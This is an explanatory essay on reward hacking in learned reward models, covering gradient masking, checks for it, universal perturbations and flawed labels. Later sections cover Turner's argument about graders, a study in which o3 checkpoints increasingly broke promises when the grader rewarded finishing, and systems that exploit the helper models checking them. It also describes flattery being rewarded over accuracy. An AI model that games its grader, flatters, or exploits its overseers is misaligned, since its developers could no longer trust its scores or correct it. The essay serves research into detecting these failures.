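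A reward model can also be random, for example if it crops each picture differently or uses dropout. Athalye and colleagues broke several defences, including one that resized and padded images at random. The strongest attack its developers tried had left accuracy at 32.8%, and averaging the gradient over many random draws reduced accuracy to zero.

Reward training averages gradients over random draws automatically, since each update uses a new draw. If the random part of each gradient is ten times as long as the part all draws share, the two parts add up to about the same length after 100 updates, because the shared part grows in proportion to the number of updates and the random part only with its square root. Randomness should therefore slow reward hacking more often than it hides it, which may be why dropout didn't stop Clark and colleagues' generator from collapsing.

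### A long chain can hide an exploitable reward

DRaFT provides the clearest example of apparent resistance in reward training. Clark and colleagues trained the same generator on the same reward model, HPSv2, and varied only how many denoising steps the gradient passed back through.

| Denoising steps in the backward pass | HPSv2 score after training |
|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 0.2695 |
| 50 (the full chain) | 0.3033 |
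| 30 | 0.3116 |
| 10 | 0.3431 |
| 5 | 0.3500 |
| 1 | 0.3467 |

The HPSv2 score rose 2.3 times as much with a single step as in the 50-step run, so it is not hard to push much above 0.30. Someone who saw only the 50-step run could conclude the opposite.

This is probably because the gradient through a chain is a product of one Jacobian per step. Over fifty steps, stretching the gradient by 20% at each step makes it about 9,000 times as long, while shrinking it by 20% at each step leaves about 0.001% of its length. The repeated stretching would explain the exploding gradients that Clark and colleagues saw.

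They tested this explanation by capping the gradient's length while training on PickScore. A very tight cap helped the 50-step runs substantially and a loose one held them back, but the cap made almost no difference to the single-step runs. It didn't fully close the gap between the 50-step and single-step runs. Capping corrects only the gradient's length, so its direction may also have been poor.

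A score of 0.35 doesn't prove that the generator was hacking the reward model, since some of the gain may reflect better pictures. The comparison shows only that the 50-step run badly underestimates how far an optimizer can push the score. The masking was also in the generator's denoising chain rather than in HPSv2, so changing the training method would remove it. A single training set-up is therefore a poor test of a reward model. Prabhudesai and colleagues found the opposite order in AlignProp, where passing the gradient through ten steps raised HPSv2 more than passing it through one.

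Defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it combine a long chain of steps with randomness, and their measured robustness has dropped repeatedly. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports successive estimates for one of them, DiffPure, on CIFAR-10. Its developers reported 70.64% accuracy under attack. A later evaluation using full gradients averaged over the randomness found 46.84%. Controlling the randomness lowered the figure to 16.8%, but this last drop isn't due only to removing gradient masking, because a defence without its randomness is also easier to attack.

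*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that replacing an approximate gradient with the full one cut another defence's accuracy from 75.59% to 24.06%. The full gradient was the stronger attack here but the weaker one in DRaFT. A tester can't know in advance which gradient will work better and should try both.

### Flat rewards also slow reinforcement learning

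Reinforcement learning doesn't need the input gradient, but it can stall for a related reason. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the outputs a policy is likely to produce. They proved that the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

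$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still give them all nearly the same score, so even an accurate model can have an uninformative gradient. Razin and colleagues proved that training against a perfectly accurate reward model can improve true quality arbitrarily more slowly than training against a very inaccurate one. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, a learned reward model whose scores varied more produced a better policy than the true reward did.

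A flat reward can also hide a hack. Suppose a policy has two possible answers, an honest one that scores 0.5 and a hack that scores 1, and initially picks the hack once in a million tries. The reward variance is only 0.00000025. If each answer has its own adjustable weight and training follows the exact gradient, the hack's probability $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. After 90% of the time it takes to reach one half, $p$ is still about 1 in 100,000. The average score would barely change for most of the run and then rise sharply, so a developer who stopped early could easily conclude that the reward model was safe.

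Razin and colleagues also showed that a reward model can be flat for one policy and not for another. A slow, uneventful run with one language model is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with a different one. Jain and colleagues' robot controllers got stuck below their critic's highest values, which also suggests that an optimizer's failure may not reflect the evaluator.

### Can a one-step test be misled?

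Kim and Sim estimate sharpness from a single step against the reward model's input gradient. This step may miss the lowest score within the same distance, so it can underestimate sharpness but not overestimate it. If the score is a staircase function of the input, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the test no direction to step in. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) used a staircase function to show this flaw in CLEVER, which estimates a classifier's robustness from its gradients.

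Kim and Sim report that the single-step estimate correlated better with their reference scores than estimates with more steps. That is a reason to use it for prediction, but it doesn't rule out masking.

Adversarial training with single-step attacks can fail more dramatically, with a classifier's robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly dropping to zero during training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls this catastrophic overfitting. In an example from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. The classifier still resisted the single-step attack used in training, so the training metrics didn't show the failure.

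*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the failure to masking. The classifier's output becomes sharply curved near the training images, so a straight-line estimate no longer finds the changes that fool the classifier. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same failure with a different single-step attack. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the failure to a backdoor, where a network learns to react to a particular trigger. They view the attack's pattern as a weak trigger.

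A reward model trained only on single-step attacks could fail in the same way and still look smooth on a single-step sharpness test. Kim and Sim's method doesn't carry quite this risk, because it freezes the reward model. But their generator is still trained, and its reward is measured after a single-step change to the picture, so it might drift towards pictures where that one step misses much lower scores nearby. Both possibilities are inferences from classifiers, and Kim and Sim didn't test for either. One test that takes little compute would be to repeat the sharpness measurement with ten or more steps at several points in training. *Fast is better than free* did something similar for classifiers by running a multi-step attack on a small batch and stopping training when robustness collapsed.

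### How to check for masking

Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs that a classifier's gradients are uninformative, such as one-step attacks that beat multi-step ones and random search that succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail. Adapting these signs to reward models gives four checks.

1. **Search harder with the gradient.** Use more steps, several random starting points and different lengths of backward pass. If a longer search ends with lower scores than a shorter one, the optimizer is having trouble. In DRaFT, comparing several lengths was enough to reveal the problem.
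2. **Transfer outputs from another evaluator.** Optimize pictures against a second reward model and score them with the first. If they score higher than pictures optimized on the first model's own gradient, that gradient is misleading. But this check can miss masking. Clark and colleagues' generator trained on PickScore reached only 0.287 on HPSv2, below the 0.303 of the 50-step run, so it would not have exposed that run's weakness.
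3. **Use an optimizer that needs only scores.** *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning exploited a wide range of image rewards and produced pictures full of artefacts. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used it to find bad text that leading reward models score highly. Sometimes no optimizer is necessary. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which adding the word "Solution", or just a colon, won high scores from language models acting as judges.
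4. **Remove all limits on the search.** A classifier's accuracy should then fall to zero, because, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out, the attack can turn every image plain grey. A reward model has no such known endpoint, but the search should at least match the highest score that any other method has reached. By that standard, the 50-step run's 0.303 clearly falls short of the 0.350 that Clark and colleagues got with five steps.

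Success in the third check is much stronger evidence than failure, because sampling is a weak way to search a space with many dimensions. In the fourth, someone still has to look at the pictures, because an unlimited search on a good reward model should also reach high scores, but with good pictures.

Another useful check is to train a policy with the reward model and have a separate judge compare the results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) did this with adversarially trained text reward models. The resulting policies stayed closer to the starting model than those trained on an ordinary reward model, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. A flat reward could explain the smaller drift but would not easily explain the judge's preference.

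Passing such checks doesn't prove that a model is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, 2022) warn that Athalye and colleagues' signs don't cover every case of masking, although many developers treat the absence of those signs as proof that a model has no masking. *Auto-ART* (2026) finds no single procedure that works in all settings.

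The checks can still separate good defences from bad ones. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied them to defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One defence withstood attacks that used its own gradient but failed when the attacker used a substitute gradient or none at all. Another, designed to reconstruct realistic images, stayed robust against all these attacks, and those using its own gradient were the most effective or nearly so. Substitute gradients sometimes worked better only when the allowed change rose to 16/255, which suggests that even this defence masks its gradient on inputs further from normal images.

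## Where does the comparison with adversarial examples break down?

The checks for gradient masking carry over fairly well from classifiers to reward models, but some other findings about adversarial examples don't. An attacker makes a small change to one image so that a frozen classifier misclassifies it, whereas a policy can change its outputs completely, has to score well on thousands of prompts with one set of weights, and sometimes trains against an evaluator that is still learning. Each of these differences affects what reward hacking should look like.

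### A policy can really improve

Any change in the evaluator's score is the sum of a change in true quality and a change in the evaluator's error:

$$\Delta r=\Delta r^*+\Delta e.$$

Adversarial attacks limit the size of the perturbation, which keeps the change in true reward, $\Delta r^*$, close to zero, so a researcher can measure an attack's success from the classifier's output alone. Reward training has no such limit, so a researcher can't tell from the score alone how much of an increase comes from reward hacking.

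*DiT-Air* (2025) describes training an image generator on HPSv2 with a method similar to DRaFT, using the 2,000 prompts on which the generator had scored lowest. HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor pictures, so the developers stopped training early. By then the pictures had fewer structural artefacts, matched their prompts better and looked more appealing. We can't use research on attacks to predict how much a policy will improve before it starts hacking the reward, because attacks are designed to change the score without improving the input.

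We also can't use the comparison to predict how much damage the hacking will do. Robustness tests usually cover changes up to a fixed size, such as 8/255 per pixel, and a generator can go far beyond that during training. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that no effective defence against unrestricted changes existed outside toy settings. Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarially trained classifiers give more meaningful gradients even well outside the range they trained on, but this benefit isn't guaranteed.

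### Shared weights favour shared tricks

A policy can't fit a separate change to each output, so it should tend to learn tricks that raise the scores of many outputs at once. The extreme case is a universal perturbation, a single pattern applied to every image, as in the work of Poursaeed and colleagues.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) computed such patterns from 10,000 photographs for each of six ImageNet classifiers. The patterns changed the label of 78% to 94% of new photographs while altering no pixel by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels. In a test on one classifier with patterns of equal overall length, the universal pattern fooled it on 85% of photographs and a random one on 10%. A random pattern built from the 100 directions most common to the classifier's weaknesses on different images fooled it on nearly 38%.

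A pattern can also generalize from very little data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one from 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, and it still fooled a classifier on more than 30% of new photographs. A generator could therefore learn a widely applicable exploit from a small set of prompts. Clark and colleagues' generator kept most of its HPSv2 gain when they trained it on prompts from a different dataset, which is consistent with this.

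Universal patterns also look different from ordinary adversarial noise. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) experimented with ten broad ImageNet classes and found that the magnified patterns contained recognizable pieces of the target class, such as birds and the heads of cats and dogs. When they cut the patterns into patches and tested each one separately, the most recognizable patches fooled the classifier most often. Universal patterns also still worked to some extent after being moved, while ordinary perturbations did no better than chance once moved by more than eight pixels.

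They then repeated Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, which tests whether a classifier can learn real classes from adversarial changes alone. This time they varied how many images each pattern had to work on.

| Images used to compute each pattern | New classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary attack) | 74.5% |
| 2 | 57.1% |
| 8 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
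| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so shared patterns still contain some non-robust features, but they carry much less useful signal than ordinary perturbations. If reward training behaves similarly, the fragile, invisible features that Ilyas and colleagues described should matter less for a generator than for an attacker.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that this is because universal patterns act as features in their own right. They compared a classifier's full list of class scores for an image alone, a perturbation alone and the two added together. With a targeted universal pattern, the scores for the sum closely followed those for the pattern, and the image had almost no influence. An ordinary perturbation had little effect by itself and worked only when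 added to its own image.

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that, in scene-labelling networks trained to resist attack, perturbations made for one image weakened edges already in it, while universal perturbations added structure typical of the target scene. A universal perturbation can't weaken existing edges in the same way because it has to work on many images, whose edges lie in different places.

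Reward hacking should then mostly add things to pictures, often visibly. Sorokin and colleagues' repeated spots of light fit this description, as does the extra detail that Clark and colleagues' generator added even to simple drawings. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that ReFL quickly raised ImageReward scores but taught the generator to make over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. This noise is consistent with the prediction, because the same noisy texture can be added to every picture. To test for a shared trick, one could copy the texture into unrelated pictures and see whether their scores rise too.

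A second reward model may also be better at catching tricks that work across many images than tricks tailored to one. Park and colleagues found that universal patterns were much less likely than ordinary perturbations to make another network choose the target class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported better transfer, with a pattern for VGG-19 fooling every other network they tested on more than half of the photographs, but they counted any change of label as a success. Reward training pushes the score in one direction, so Park's targeted result is probably the better guide.

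A generator can, however, adapt a trick to each prompt rather than repeat one fixed pattern. Baluja and Fischer's attack networks did this with handwritten digits. They left the large empty areas of the image unchanged, often darkened faint strokes, and produced none of the salt-and-pepper noise common in other attacks. Shared weights may therefore favour coherent changes even when the changes differ between images, though the penalty for departing from the original digit probably also helped.

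### An evaluator that keeps learning

An exploit that works against a frozen reward model keeps working throughout training, so training keeps rewarding it. A critic, however, can correct its overestimates as new data arrive. We should therefore expect exploitation to last when the evaluator is frozen, and to be briefer and followed by recovery when the evaluator keeps learning.

Retraining doesn't always eliminate exploits, though. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a classifier for five more passes through its data, adding universal patterns to half of the images. New patterns computed for the retrained classifier fooled it on 76.2% of photographs, down from 93.7%. After a second round the figure was 80.0%, and further rounds brought no improvement. A robot's critic may do better because the robot's action has only a few dimensions in which new errors can appear, but bootstrapping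 can spread the critic's errors.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that when people correct a reward model during training, the system being trained may find exploits faster than people can label them, or learn to fool the labelers. Pathwise training makes the first problem worse. Prabhudesai and colleagues' generator collapsed within two epochs under full backpropagation, and collecting new human comparisons that often would be expensive.

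### When the evaluator learned the wrong goal

When an adversarial example fools a classifier, the classifier disagrees with the people who labelled its training images, who would still call an altered image of a panda a panda. When reward hacking comes from biased labels, the reward model makes no such error, because it scores the output as its labellers would.

Flattery in language models is a simple example. Suppose annotators compare answers to requests for essay feedback. When two answers are equally accurate, the annotators choose the more flattering one 70% of the time. When two are equally flattering, they choose the more accurate one 60% of the time. Under the usual preference loss, flattery then adds $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$ points of reward and accuracy adds $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. If the two effects are additive, a flattering but inaccurate answer scores 0.44 points higher than an accurate,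 blunt one, which corresponds to winning 61% of comparisons.

A reward model that perfectly learned annotators' preference for flattering answers would train a policy to flatter at the expense of accuracy. Smoothing the reward wouldn't help, nor would adversarial training, a larger network or more labels from the same annotators. A second reward model trained on their choices would agree with the first. Sampling should find the exploit easily, since flattering answers are common in ordinary text. Experts who check the answers for accuracy could detect it, and so could annotators given new instructions.

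The same applies to length if annotators tend to choose the longer of two equally good answers. Like saturation in pictures, length can also cause a true prediction error if a policy later writes answers far longer than any the annotators compared.

A hand-written reward can be wrong in this way even without a network. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, uses the story of King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, and so turned his food and his daughter to gold too.

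Correct labels can also lead to a wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. The classifier looked accurate because the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data. A hospital's X-ray style is closer to a non-robust feature, but it may be visible, and a tiny change may not reverse it.

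Evaluators can also fail to respond to something they should penalize. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* examined widely used rewards for aesthetics, human preference and prompt matching, and found that all of them failed to penalize structural artefacts. A defect that people can see barely affects the score, which is almost the reverse of an adversarial example, where a change that people can't see affects it a lot. Penalizing steep slopes wouldn't correct this, since the slope is already too flat. The paper instead adds a separate reward that detects artefacts.

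### Search during training and search by the policy

An attack program searches for an input that fools the classifier. Pathwise training involves a similar search, but the training code performs it, and the trained policy may not search at all.

If the reward model overrates bright pictures, each pathwise update to the earlier generator, whose only weight sets brightness, increases that weight until every picture is nearly white. Every output of the trained generator then exploits the reward model, but the generator has learned only one number for brightness. Its inputs are a prompt and noise, not the score or its gradient, so it would go on making the same pictures if someone deleted the reward model or reversed its scores.

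Real generators have many more weights, but the update works the same way and does not require the policy to represent the evaluator. For example, Baluja and Fischer's attack networks, once trained, altered new images without access to the classifier.

A policy can also do the searching itself, for example by predicting how a grader will score several possible outputs and choosing the one with the highest predicted score. Its choice would depend on its predictions about the grader, so it could switch to a new exploit without further training if those predictions changed. Outputs that exploit a reward model don't show whether the policy that produced them searches in this way.

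### Turner's argument about graders

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against building agents of the second kind. He considered a design in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's only motive is to get the highest score. Suppose the developers want diamonds and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. The actor's goal is then a high estimate, and it pursues diamonds only as a means to one.

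No grader is right about every possible plan. The more plans an actor considers, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one ranks first because the grader overrated it, which is called the optimizer's curse. Turner concluded that a capable actor that picks plans by their scores would in effect be looking for adversarial inputs to its grader. He doubted that a smarter grader would solve the problem, because an actor that understood how the grader worked could design plans around its weaknesses. The problem would also arise for goals as simple as planting flowers.

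Turner illustrated the alternative with two children. One wants his mother to think he is working hard, and the other wants to work hard. They behave alike at first. As the first child comes to understand his mother better, he finds ways to convince her without working hard. The second child has no reason to look for them. Turner argued that an agent could likewise value diamonds directly. It might still compare a few plans and pick the one that seemed best, but a high rating wouldn't be its goal, so it would want to avoid plans that fooled its own judgement. In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

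The strongest reply in the comments was that giving an agent the right values raises a similar problem. Suppose the developers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones during training and reward the agent for it. The agent may come to value pictures of diamonds, and a capable agent would pursue them as effectively as it would real diamonds. It wouldn't be trying to fool anyone, but the developers would get much the same result as if it had fooled its grader. On this view, the evaluator's errors under Turner's proposal affect the agent's training instead of its decisions.

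Turner answered that imperfect values can still lead to good outcomes, but a single badly overrated plan can ruin an agent that maximizes a grader's score. His critic replied that a grader needn't be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. A grader that has access to the reasoning behind a plan, and improves along with the agent, might meet that standard.

Other commenters questioned whether limiting the search is enough. An agent that considers only three plans still needs a process to generate them, and that process might favour bad ones. People don't compare every possible plan, yet they still talk themselves into cults and scams. One commenter worked out that choosing a distribution of plans to maximize the average score, minus a penalty for departing from an initial distribution, gives the same formula as the KL-penalized optimum for image generators.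 The penalty strongly discourages bizarre plans, but a large enough error in the score can still outweigh it.

Turner's warning applies most directly to systems that optimize a score as they run, such as the planners that Tian and colleagues tested, whose plans got worse with further search on some tasks. A generator trained with DRaFT does not search when it draws a picture, so its reward hacking is not evidence for or against his claim about motives. But it does support his critics' point that training with a flawed evaluator can teach a policy bad behavior even if the policy does not aim for a high score.

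### Language models that side with the grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether language models act on beliefs about their graders, which they call reward-seeking. A model can earn high rewards without representing its grader, so they changed what a model believed and measured whether its behaviour changed accordingly. They trained two copies of each model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies coding tasks that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

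They tested checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, that included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On coding tasks about harmless style choices, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The brightness generator would not show this shift towards the grader because it has no beliefs about a grader.

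The run trained o3 with reinforcement learning, so a model can learn to target its grader without backpropagation through that grader. "Grader" here means any automated process that scores outputs, including a test script, so it may not be a neural network. The results come from checkpoints without safety training and from beliefs that the researchers instilled, so they don't show how often released models behave this way.

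A reward-seeking model could undermine a common remedy for reward hacking, which is to improve the evaluator and retrain. If a policy has only learned a bad habit, retraining should weaken the habit. Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking model might instead update its beliefs about what earns reward in that setting. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets the same reward as one that does what its developers intend, so training can't easily favour the second.

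### Systems that optimize against their helpers

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* treats both kinds of search together. Many plans for making advanced AI safe use helper models to train or check a main system. The essay argues that essentially all current machine-learning systems can be exploited, and that such a plan fails if the main system exploits the helpers. It accepts that the adversary may be a simple training algorithm such as gradient descent.

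Its main evidence that greater ability won't remove the problem comes from the board game Go. An attacking program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo, despite being trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Go is a two-player contest, so its strongest programs should be unusually hard to exploit. But one weakness can decide a game, whereas a reward model has to be wrong about many outputs before it spoils a policy's average behaviour.

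The essay subjectively rates each plan on the main system's ability to exploit a helper and its incentive to do so. It rates reinforcement learning on a learned reward model as medium for ability and high for incentive. It rates imitating human demonstrations as less risky because a system gains little from fooling anyone. Pathwise training would probably deserve a higher ability rating, since the training code has full access to the reward model's gradient, even though the finished policy has none.

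A helper that only checks the main system gives it no direct incentive to cheat, but can still create some indirect pressure. In the essay's example, a developer uses the helper to decide when to abort a run or change its settings. A reference evaluator can have the same problem. If developers train many image generators on HPSv2 and keep the checkpoint with the best PickScore, they are selecting on PickScore, much as best-of-N does. The selection is weak compared with thousands of gradient steps, but the winning PickScore will tend to be too high, so measuring the chosen generator's quality requires a judge that wasn't used to choose it.
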